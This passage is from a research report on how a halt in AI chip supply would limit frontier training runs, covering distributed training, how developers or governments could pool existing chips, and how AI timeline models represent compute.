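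Data parallelism requires each site to hold a full copy of the model. Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each site some of the layers, but sites can sit idle while they wait for one another. *GeoPipe* (2025) reports cutting the share of time sites sit idle by 79% compared with a standard schedule, on models of up to 72 billion parameters. It relied on an optical network that loses no data, whereas ordinary long-distance links lose more data than links inside a data centre. *CrossPipe* (2025) combines pipeline and data parallelism for cloud customers who cannot get enough GPUs in one region.

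These results suggest that a fleet-wide run is feasible, though it would probably lose between a few percent and half of its effective compute. But there is no public evidence at that scale. Published tests of infrequent synchronisation used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and nobody outside the leading companies knows what those companies have tried privately.

### Sites with different owners

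A training run that used a quarter of the world's AI chips would have to combine several developers' fleets. At the end of 2025, it would have needed nearly all of OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's chips combined. Epoch AI's 2024 study arrived at a similar share, 26% of American AI data-centre capacity, by assuming that the leading company would have a third of that capacity and use 80% of its share for one run. But no developer had close to a third of the world's chips.

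The number of sites has become less of an obstacle. The ten largest that Epoch AI listed for the end of 2025 held about 2.6 million H100e, so assembling 4 million would have taken more than twenty sites. By late November 2026, the four largest held 4.1 million. These four sites belonged to different companies and held only about a tenth of the stock expected at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, 86 tracked sites accounted for an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September, so a quarter of the stock would equal more than half of the compute at those sites.

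Different owners also tend to have different chips. A tightly linked run is only as fast as its slowest chip, and the model has to be split into more pieces to fit on chips with less memory. Nvidia's A100, the generation before the H100, does not support the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic common in newer training runs. Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips also use different software, so engineers have to adapt the training program to each and check that the results are compatible.

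A developer can have this problem within its own fleet. Anthropic trains at Amazon's sites, which use Trainium chips, and in May 2026 it also signed a deal for all the capacity of Colossus 1. That site has three kinds of Nvidia chip, the H100, H200 and B200, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026).

Infrequent synchronisation helps here too. If each group of chips is uniform, engineers can divide the model to suit that group, and the groups only have to exchange parameters in a common format. Douillard and colleagues tried this with two generations of TPU, one 18% slower than the other, and added random differences in speed. When all eight groups waited for one another, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When the system waited only briefly for slower groups, this rose to 100% with about the same benchmark scores. With no wait at all, the average score on image tasks fell from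 about 37 to 26.

The same team tested borrowing chips for part of a run. Four groups of chips trained throughout, and up to twelve more joined and left, as they might if their owner needed them by day. With all twelve, training took 62% as long as without them, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism. The models were small and the chips were closely related. None of the published experiments cited here combined Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium in one run, which a run using a quarter of the world's AI chips would almost certainly have to do.

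Consumer GPUs would contribute little because they have too little memory to hold a large model, and home connections typically upload at only about 60 megabits a second. With ordinary data parallelism at that speed, training a model like DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years. Chips in small data centres would be more useful, but each extra site requires more coordination and reduces efficiency somewhat.

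Chinese chips are another separate group. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e of capacity in Ascend chips, 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in August. An American developer would gain little by adapting its software to Ascend chips, even if politics allowed it. A Chinese developer would have more reason to, but would start with a much smaller pool of chips.

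### Spreading out reinforcement learning

Chips that are poor for *pretraining*, in which a model learns by predicting text, may still be useful for *reinforcement learning*. In this later stage, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Each machine can generate attempts on its own. It occasionally receives an updated copy of the model and sends back mainly text, which takes little bandwidth.

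The machines can also keep working with a slightly old copy of the model, often two to five updates behind, while a new one arrives. The company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, with more than 800 computers generating attempts. These computers used four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model, partly because the developers discarded attempts that the model could learn nothing from.

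*TensorHub* (2026) reports a test with the training chips in one data centre and the generating chips in another. At first, each generating GPU waited 7.8 seconds for a new copy of the model. When one group fetched the copy and passed it to its neighbours, that group waited 2.5 seconds and the others waited 0.45 seconds.

If a large run had INTELLECT-2's four-to-one split between generating text and training, only 800,000 of 4 million H100e would need to be closely connected for training. Colossus 2 or OpenAI's Abilene site could hold that many, and the other 3.2 million could be almost anywhere with a decent connection. That would greatly raise the technical ceiling on the run share. The run's FLOP count would rise by less, because text generation is limited by memory speed and leaves much of each chip's arithmetic capacity unused.

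The advantage also depends on how much of the run is pretraining. A run that is mostly pretraining gains little, and developers do not publish how they divide their compute between the two stages.

### Running for longer

A developer could also get more FLOP from its existing chips by training for longer, which avoids nearly all the networking problems. In 270 days, Colossus 2 alone could perform about 1.4×10^28 FLOP, the same amount that a quarter of the end-2025 stock could perform in 100 days.

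Training runs rarely last more than six months, because better chips and training methods would make the model outdated before it was finished. Epoch AI's 2024 study allowed for runs of two to nine months. During an outage there would be few new chips to wait for, so longer runs would make more sense than they do now. But new training methods would still appear, and a developer that had committed its chips to a nine-month run could not easily use them.

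A longer run also delivers its model later. Going from 100 to 270 days multiplies its compute by 2.7, but if the largest run normally grows 5× a year, the trend rises by a factor of 2.1 during the extra 170 days. The developer ends up only about 27% ahead of where 100-day runs on trend would have put it, which equals less than two months of growth. It can gain this only once, because repeating the gain would require an even longer run.

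## How a company or a government could take a larger share of existing chips

A developer would have to get control of a quarter of the world's AI chips before it could use them for one run. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the chips they use from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

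A developer normally raises its share by getting many of the new chips. OpenAI's share of the working stock rose by about three percentage points in 2025 because it obtained about 12% of the computing capacity added that year. If deliveries stopped, the same gain would require about half a million H100e that others were already using.

### Reassigning chips within a company

Google could make the largest transfer without buying or renting anything. It had around 4 million working H100e at the end of 2025, and Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million of them. According to Epoch AI, Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to outside customers and runs Gemini models for businesses. DeepMind shares the other half with internal uses such as recommender systems, which pick videos and adverts for each user. If Google gave all its chips to DeepMind,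 DeepMind's fleet share would rise from 10% to about 25%.

To do this, Google would have to drop its cloud customers, including Anthropic, which rents Google's TPUs. It would also have to switch off systems that its other products depend on. Meta faces a similar choice on a smaller scale, because its recommender systems support the advertising business that pays for its chips.

OpenAI and Anthropic have less to reassign. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so it could probably redirect chips quickly. But serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Even if Anthropic stopped serving customers altogether, its chips for research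 and training would increase by little more than a third.

### Outbidding other renters

A developer that has already committed all its own chips could try to rent more. Competition for rented chips was intense even without a supply shock. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause. Anthropic's computing bill reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

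Anthropic could have paid more for chips. In the second quarter, it earned $2.08 in revenue for every dollar it spent on computing, so the price of its chips could have roughly doubled before computing alone used up its revenue. However, chips in a training run earn nothing until the model is ready. A higher bill would also be risky because Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

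Long contracts would keep many chips off the market at any price. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade. According to the report, about 80% of this was spending that Anthropic could not cancel or would have to pay even if it did not use the chips. Contracts like these make it hard for a competitor to outbid Anthropic for the chips it already rents, and just as hard for Anthropic to take chips from other tenants with similar contracts.

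Many of the contracts also cover capacity that does not exist yet. In *Anthropic, Amended*, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counted $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements that either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include a right to terminate. A developer with large orders for future years might get few of those chips after a shock. It would then have to buy capacity on the short-term market, where Anthropic was already spending $5.0 billion a quarter on more expensive capacity.

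### Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1

After running short of chips, Anthropic leased a whole site from a competitor in May 2026. It had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80× in the first quarter. SpaceX would provide all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, within the month, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Those GPUs amount to about 300,000 H100e, equal to a quarter of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. By comparison, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large American data centre typically takes about two years from approval to first operation.

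Anthropic paid a high price for this speed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings, reports that Anthropic's price in June was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. If the roughly 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 were Blackwells, at about 2.5 H100e each, the lease covered roughly 560,000 H100e at $27,000 each per year. An H100 typically rents for much less, about $15,000 a year. The companies later enlarged the deal, and Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX completes delivery, which should happen in December.

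SpaceX had unusual reasons to rent out the chips. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centres because of network delays and mismatched chips. SpaceX was also filling Colossus 2 with newer hardware. During an outage in chip supply, no newer hardware would arrive, so an owner that gave up a site could not replace it.

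Short leases make it easier to assemble a large fleet, but they also let the owners take their chips back sooner. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, asked for a short lease because SpaceX "might need it back" if compute became very scarce. Under the October terms, either company can give 90 days' notice of termination from January 2027 on one agreement and from March 2027 on the other. If a shock came after that, SpaceX could take the chips back within about three months.

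Anthropic used the site's chips to serve customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, and did not train a larger model on them. The lease therefore shows that about 2% of the world's end-2025 stock can change hands in a few weeks when both sides want it to, but not that an owner would sell in an outage or that a buyer would use the chips for a single training run.

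Even Google, which owns more chips than anyone, has agreed to rent some from SpaceX. Robonomics's *SpaceX* quotes a filing in which Google agrees to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from October 2026. Per GPU, that is more than twice what Anthropic agreed to pay in June, although Google may be getting newer chips.

### Mergers

A merger would avoid negotiating site by site. A merged OpenAI and Anthropic would have had 18–24% of the working stock at the end of 2025, but would still have depended on the same cloud companies. Competition authorities might also block the merger or take months to approve it.

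SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. This is the only recent merger of this kind, and it gave xAI's chips an owner with more money but did not combine two large fleets. Within a few months, SpaceX was renting many of the chips to competitors.

### How many chips each government can reach

A government can most easily control chips on its own territory, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the United States' share of high-performance AI compute in 2025 at about 75% and the European Union's at less than 5%.

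The table applies these percentages to the 16 million H100e working at the end of 2025.

| Territory | Share of the world's AI compute | H100e at the end of 2025 | Multiple of OpenAI's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72–75% | 11.5–12 million | 6.6–6.9 |
| China | about 10% | 1.6 million | 0.9 |
| European Union | under 5% | under 0.8 million | under 0.5 |

Only the United States could make the leading developer's fleet several times larger by pooling the chips within its borders. China could have assembled a fleet about the size of OpenAI's, and the whole European Union could have assembled one less than half that size. The American government could probably pool somewhat more chips than the table shows, because American companies also own data centres abroad, but the host governments might object.

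### A national AI project

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that a US government project could complete a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, around 500 times the largest known in 2025. The estimate assumes that the United States puts its AI computing into this single project and spends about $244 billion a year on it, the same fraction of GDP as it spent on the Apollo programme.

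Most of that increase would come from buying new chips. Berg and Ho valued the AI training hardware already in the country at about $99 billion and projected further purchases of about $230 billion a year. After one year, the original hardware would make up less than a third of the total by cost, and even less of the computing capacity, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The project would end up with about 27 million H100e. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan might prevent Nvidia from supplying the new chips.

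The estimate relevant to a chip supply shock, given in one of their footnotes, is that pooling existing resources without extra spending would multiply the compute available to the largest project by four or five. They equate this gain to about one year of normal growth. The fleet figures for the end of 2025 give a similar result. The five largest fleets combined were 3.5 times the size of OpenAI's, and all the chips in the United States were nearly seven times its size.

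A government would also need time to use the chips well. Developers usually work up to a very large run through smaller experiments and trial runs, which they have to do one after another. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. If a government suddenly gave a developer five times as many chips, the developer might need months to prepare a run that could use them.

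### What the American government could compel

The president's main tool would probably be the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets the government allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and require companies to fulfil its contracts before those of other customers. The government invoked it more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. Berg and Ho expect a national AI project to use it to get power equipment sooner.

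Using the law on chips already running would be new. The government could order computing time from a cloud company and demand priority, which is close to what the law describes. But no court appears to have decided whether such an order could displace customers with existing contracts for months, or force one developer to lend its chips for another's training run.

Seizing data centres outright would be harder. The original act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. These limits could matter less if Congress passed a new law, or if companies cooperated in a war because the government paid them well. But a government that met resistance might spend much of a 20-month outage in court.

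People also disagree about whether a pooled project would make good use of its chips. The main argument that a single Western AI project would speed up progress is that it would combine compute now split among competitors. Sceptics reply that progress also depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which research to pursue and how to fix a failing run. A badly managed project with ten times the budget might achieve less than a good company. A single project would probably also be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas.

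Nobody has measured how these effects balance, so the sceptics' case is plausible but unproven. If they are right, a government could still raise the run share substantially, but the larger run would speed up AI development by less than one would expect from its FLOP count. The government could limit this loss by giving the chips to the best existing developer instead of creating a new organisation.

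### China under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, so Chinese developers have some experience of scarcity. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one developer to keep up. The paper predicted that China would match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 GPUs, and possibly later clusters of 300,000–500,000 or more. It also predicted that concentrating chips this way would fail once a single training run needed millions of GPUs.

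China has the political means to concentrate its chips. In 2022 the government launched a network to share computing power across the country, much as a power grid shares electricity. But the network's 2025 target of 300 exaflops was equivalent to only about 75,000 H100s by CSIS's conversion.

The known sites are also small. Huawei's campus at Horinger grew from 19,000 H100e in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, and Epoch AI projects 141,000 in early 2028. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) says the campus probably serves many users, so one developer would get only part of it. A larger site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has about 123,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may use it.

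These sites do not suggest that China's chips are unusually concentrated. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (in Russian) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that Chinese companies have access to 4.6 million H100e in 2026, including about 1 million that they rent abroad. That leaves about 3.6 million in China, of which Ulanqab has about 3%. By comparison, Colossus 2 has about 5% of the chips that the United States may have by the end of the year.

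Evidence on individual runs is scarce. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of an H100's speed, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. If Meituan's chips were as fast as the 910C, the run used about 38,000 H100e. That is roughly 1% of the AI chips in China, a smaller share than Grok 4's training run used of the world's AI chips.

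Chinese developers kept enlarging their training runs while chips were scarce, but more slowly than developers elsewhere. Epoch AI found in early 2025 that the compute used to train leading Chinese language models had grown about 3× a year since late 2021, compared with 5× elsewhere. There is little public evidence that Chinese developers sustained this growth by taking a larger share of the country's chip stock. They may have concentrated chips in ways that outsiders can't see, since CSIS expected China to hide its largest clusters.

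China's chip supply also kept growing, so it is a poor model of a stock that has stopped growing. The Institute for Progress expects the capacity available to Chinese companies to nearly double in 2027, to 8.8 million H100e. Much of the growth has come from sources that a shock in Taiwan would also cut off. Smugglers had brought in somewhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total, excluding the foreign chips that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. American rules generally allow such rentals.

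China's own factories have contributed much less. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce under 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese chips also have less reliable software, so developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

Chinese models trail American ones by less than the gap in chips would suggest. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training, but that the best Chinese models are only about 6.5 months behind. If training runs grow 5× a year, a 16-fold difference in their size corresponds to a lag of about 21 months. *Distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, explains part of the difference. It helps followers catch up, but it would not help the world's leading developer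 during a global outage.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November the American government and AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once. If they succeed, Chinese developers will have to rely much more on the chips they already have. The size of their largest training runs over the next year or two may then provide better evidence of whether they respond by concentrating those chips.

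### Low, middle and high share ceilings

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the evidence, cites an estimate of 10–40% for a single company's share of AI chips. The evidence on ownership supports about the same range for the maximum fleet share. The table also gives the run share if the developer uses 60% of its fleet for one run, as xAI apparently did for Grok 4.

| Share ceiling | Fleet share | Run share | How the developer gets the chips |
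|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 6% | It keeps its own fleet and gets almost nothing from others |
| Middle | 25% | 15% | It reassigns chips within a large owner, or merges with or rents from a competitor |
| High | 40% | 24% | The American government pools chips for it |

The low ceiling assumes that owners respond to a shock by keeping their chips, as Musk wanted to be able to do, and that long contracts let other tenants keep the chips they rent. A leading developer would then have about the same share of chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and could make its training run larger only by cutting back its other work.

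Google could reach the middle ceiling with the chips it already owns, and OpenAI and Anthropic could nearly reach it by merging. OpenAI could also reach it alone by leasing about 2.3 million more H100e, equivalent to nearly eight sites like Colossus 1. The middle ceiling is the most reasonable central assumption because reaching it requires large sacrifices but no new legal powers. It is still well beyond any transfer of existing chips so far.

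To reach the high ceiling, the US government would need just over half of the chips in the country. In a war, it might get them by combining the five largest fleets, which had 38% of the world's working stock at the end of 2025, and adding some cloud capacity to replace any of their chips that are abroad. Taking every chip in the country would give it 72–75% of the world's working stock, but this would shut down all other AI services there, including those used by its own agencies and armed forces.

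These ceilings apply to a shock in the next year or so. The leaders' shares may keep rising while deliveries continue. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two leading developers start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows 4× a year while the global stock grows 3×. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the shock comes later, the leaders may already have a larger share of the chips, which would leave a smaller share for them to take.

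## Where AI timeline models hold compute and where a shock would enter

A share ceiling affects a forecast only if the timeline model can represent it. Most of these models compare the compute needed to train an AI with a given ability to the compute a developer will have each year. The forecast date is when the available compute reaches the amount needed. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so modellers often count *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. A chip supply shock reduces physical compute, which some models track for the whole world, some for one company and some only for one training run.

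### Spending and price

Ajeya Cotra's *biological anchors* report (2020) estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, by comparison with the human brain. For the available compute, it uses a simple product:

FLOP in the largest run = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar

Tom Davidson summarises her projections in his takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In them, FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run rises to about $200 billion, then grows by only 3% a year.

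This calculation does not include chips. It assumes a developer can buy as much computing as it can pay for at the projected price, so closing every fab in Taiwan would not affect the result unless the user changed the price or the spending. Price is the more natural input to change, because scarcity makes each FLOP more expensive, but the user has to decide by how much. If the price doubled and spending stayed the same, the run would be half as large, equivalent to losing 2.5 years of price improvements. If the developer also doubled its spending, the run would be as large as before.

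In effect, that developer has outbid other users for their chips. But the model does not track who lost chips or whether enough existed, so a user could accidentally enter a budget that buys more computing power than the world has.

### A fraction of the world's compute

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) extends Cotra's framework and comes closest to the argument about reallocation. It splits spending on the largest run into two parts:

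spending on the largest run = global spending on FLOP × fraction of global FLOP in the run

Davidson guesses that global spending on compute will double about every three years, based on the growth of semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a fab and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. The fraction of global FLOP used by the largest training run grows much faster once companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which happens in the model when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. The fraction then rises until it reaches a cap, and is about 10% a few years after the wake-up.

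The speed of this rise matters during an outage, and Davidson gives two different rates for it: about threefold a year, and a continuous growth rate of 72%, which is only a doubling each year. His simplified calculation matches the doubling, since effective compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year while the fraction is rising and by 0.4 afterwards, and the difference of 0.3 is a factor of two. Starting from the Grok 4 run's share of about 2%, the largest run would reach 10% of the world's compute in 1.5 years at the faster rate and 2.3 years at the slower one, so it would reach 10% within a 20-month outage only at the faster rate.

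Davidson's equation also uses annual spending, which pays for new chips. Setting that spending to zero for a year would reduce the largest run to zero, as though every installed chip had stopped working. The full model avoids this because it separates the accumulated stock of chips from annual production. A supply shock would enter the full model as a cut in production, with no direct change to the stock.

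The effect depends on when the shock comes. If the fraction is well below its cap, it can keep rising and make up for some of the missing chips. Once it reaches the cap, the run can grow only as fast as the stock. When Davidson wrote, he thought the fraction had room to grow by three to four orders of magnitude, and that this room would shrink to one or two by 2030. Grok 4's fraction was 2%, which left room to grow by a factor of 50 at most, or 1.7 orders of magnitude, so developers had probably used up much of the room by 2025.

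Epoch AI's GATE (2025) sets its training requirement in a similar way but places it inside a model of the whole economy. Investment adds to a global pool of computing hardware, which the economy uses both to train AI and to run it. A user would represent the shock by limiting investment in new hardware. GATE also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid increases in investment expensive and would slow the recovery after the fabs reopened. But it has no separate companies, so it cannot show one developer taking chips from another.

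### Global chips and company shares

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which underlies the *AI 2027* scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, models companies separately. It projects that the global stock of AI chips will grow 2.25× a year, from 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. More efficient chips contribute a factor of about 1.35 a year, and making more chips contributes a factor of about 1.65.

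Dean's forecast has been close so far. He projected 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimates for that date are 20 million sold and 16 million working. He projected 40 million for the end of 2026, near the 42 million that Epoch AI's growth rate implies.

Dean estimates AI chip production from the supply of wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so a user can model a specific disaster by cutting the inputs it would affect. Losing Taiwan would remove most of the wafers and packaging, while a war in Korea would remove most of the memory, since SK Hynix alone makes about 60% of it.

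How much a shock reduces AI chip production depends on which input it hits. Dean expected packaging and memory, not wafers, to limit production through 2027. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced wafer lines in 2023 and would use no more than about 40% by 2027. Even at 40%, the lines could lose more than half their output and still make enough wafers for every AI chip, if AI companies outbid the makers of phones and laptops. Losing half of the packaging capacity would halve AI chip production almost at once.

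Dean calculates the compute for a training run by multiplying the global stock by the leading company's share and by the fraction of that company's compute that goes to training. The table gives his figures for the scenario's fictional models, along with the run share calculated from them.

| Model and training period | Global stock (H100e) | Company's share | Used for training | Run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
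| Agent-0, Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 million | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1, Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 million | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2, Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 million | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3, Mar 2027 – Aug 2027 | 60 million | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4, Aug 2027 – Dec 2027 | 80 million | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

The run share peaks at 5% and then falls because the company moves more of its chips to research experiments, even though the company's share of the world's chips keeps rising.

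Suppose that chip production stopped at the end of 2026 and the stock stayed at 40 million H100e. Training Agent-4 takes about 2.9 million. If the company still had 14% of the world's chips, it could train Agent-4 on schedule by using about half of its chips instead of a fifth, but it would have to give up many of its experiments.

Freezing the stock while letting the leading company's share rise as planned implicitly assumes that the company takes chips from other users. In the forecast, its fleet grows from about 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 20 million at the end of 2027, while the world's stock grows from 8.5 million to 100 million, so the company needs only about a fifth of the new chips. It also builds its own data centres, which hold about 6% of the world's AI compute by the end. With no new chips, raising its share from 14% to 20% of a frozen 40 million would mean taking 2.4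 million H100e from other users, which is more than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

The expected rise is realistic as long as chip deliveries continue. Dean projects that the leading company's compute will grow 3.4× a year, and Epoch AI reported forecasts that imply growth of about 4× for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

The faster the chip stock is assumed to grow, the further a shock leaves it below trend. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* builds on Dean's but has growth slowing from about 2.2× a year to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A one-year halt in growth would leave the world with 45% of the chips it would otherwise have had if the stock had been growing at 2.2× a year, and 80% at 1.25×. On this forecast, a war in 2031 would therefore leave compute much closer to its trend than the same war in 2027.

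### One project's compute

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which follows a single leading AI project. The modellers set that project's compute and number of human researchers as inputs for each year, and they assume that growth in both slows over time.

The main milestone is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective compute this requires. Physical compute contributes by making training runs larger and by letting researchers run more experiments to improve the software. When the forecasters switched to the new model, slower projected growth in compute and staff delayed their date for a similar milestone by about a year.

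In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made their timelines model easier to use for studying a chip shock by explicitly simulating the leading AI model's training run. Previously, better algorithms took effect in the simulation as soon as researchers found them, whereas a real developer has to train a model before benefiting from them. The authors made the change partly to predict the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development. A user could represent a chip shock by lowering the same compute inputs.

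But the model has no global stock, so the user can't work out from it how far to lower them. The user has to decide separately how many chips the project could get from others during the outage.

The starting inputs may also be too low. The forecasters have not updated them since December 2025, and Halstead writes that he now expects more investment in AI than he did then. If the leading project's compute would have grown faster without the shock, holding it flat sets the project back more than the model shows.

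Some forecasts do not include compute. One is a simple alternative in the update, based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2×, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20×. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The user can account for a war only by lengthening the doubling time, and the calculation provides no way to estimate by how much.

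Any trend plotted against calendar time has the same limitation. Another method avoids it by predicting AI company revenue from capabilities instead of dates. In that method, a slowdown in data-centre construction slows capability growth, which delays revenue.

### How to enter the same shock in each model

The table compares the models. "Share" covers both the run share and the fleet share.

| Model | Compute quantity | Global stock? | Can the share rise? | Where the shock enters |
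|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Spending on the largest run × FLOP per dollar | No | Only through higher spending | Price per FLOP, or spending |
| Full Takeoff Model | Global compute × fraction in the largest run | Yes | Yes, up to a cap | Global chip production |
| GATE | Global compute for training and running AI | Yes | Only between training and use, not between companies | Investment in new hardware |
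| AI 2027 compute forecast | Global stock × company's share × fraction used for training | Yes | Yes, as the user sets it | Wafers, packaging or memory |
| AI Futures Model | One leading project's compute | No | Only inside the input the user supplies | The project's compute in each year |
| Simple uplift trend | None | No | No | The doubling time |

In a model that tracks the global chip stock and gives the largest run a fixed share of it, a shock shrinks the run by the same proportion as the stock. If the stock stays flat over a year in which it would have grown 2.5×, the run ends the year at 40% of its planned size. Doubling the run's share raises that to 80%, and multiplying the share by 2.5 restores the planned size. A model without a global stock can produce the same results, but only if the user calculates the new size of the run or fleet separately and enters it.

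Data from Epoch AI can be used to break down growth in the largest run's compute. Training compute has grown through faster chips (1.41× a year), more chips (1.69×) and longer training (1.53×). Multiplied together, these give about 3.6× a year, a little less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly, because some figures are missing for some models.

An outage would stop faster chips from arriving, but a developer could still use more of the existing ones or train for longer. The table shows how large a run of size 100 could become after one year.

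| What the developer can do | Size after one year |
|---|---|
| Train for longer, on the same chips | 153 |
| Train for longer and add chips at the usual rate | 259 |
| Train for longer and add enough chips to make up for their lower speed | 365 |

To match normal growth, as in the last row, the developer would have to multiply the run's chips, measured in H100e, by 2.4. This would raise the run share from 2% to nearly 5%, still under the low ceiling of 6%. The user of a model without a global stock has to do this calculation before using the model, and repeat it for each year of the outage with a larger share each time.

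### Adding the delay directly

A forecaster can also leave compute alone and estimate the damage from a war as a whole. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this for AI that can perform nearly all valuable human work at human cost or less, and that is already in wide use by 2043. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4%. One of the ten is that no war derails progress, which they put at 70%:

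1 − (0.40 × 0.75) = 0.70

The 40% is the chance of a severe war by 2042, mostly because of Taiwan. Six superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. If the risk stays constant, that becomes 36% over fifteen years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders lean towards somewhat lower figures for a world without rapid AI progress, but raise them because they think such progress would make war more likely. The 75% is the chance that such a war would delay the AI past 2042.

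They expect an invasion to drastically cut TSMC's output for AI for many years, whether or not anyone bombs the fabs. Engineers might refuse to work for the occupiers, or foreign suppliers might disable the software that the machines need. Even a peaceful takeover could send the chips to Chinese buyers. But they predict that an invasion would delay this kind of AI by years only if it comes before the world has built enough hardware.

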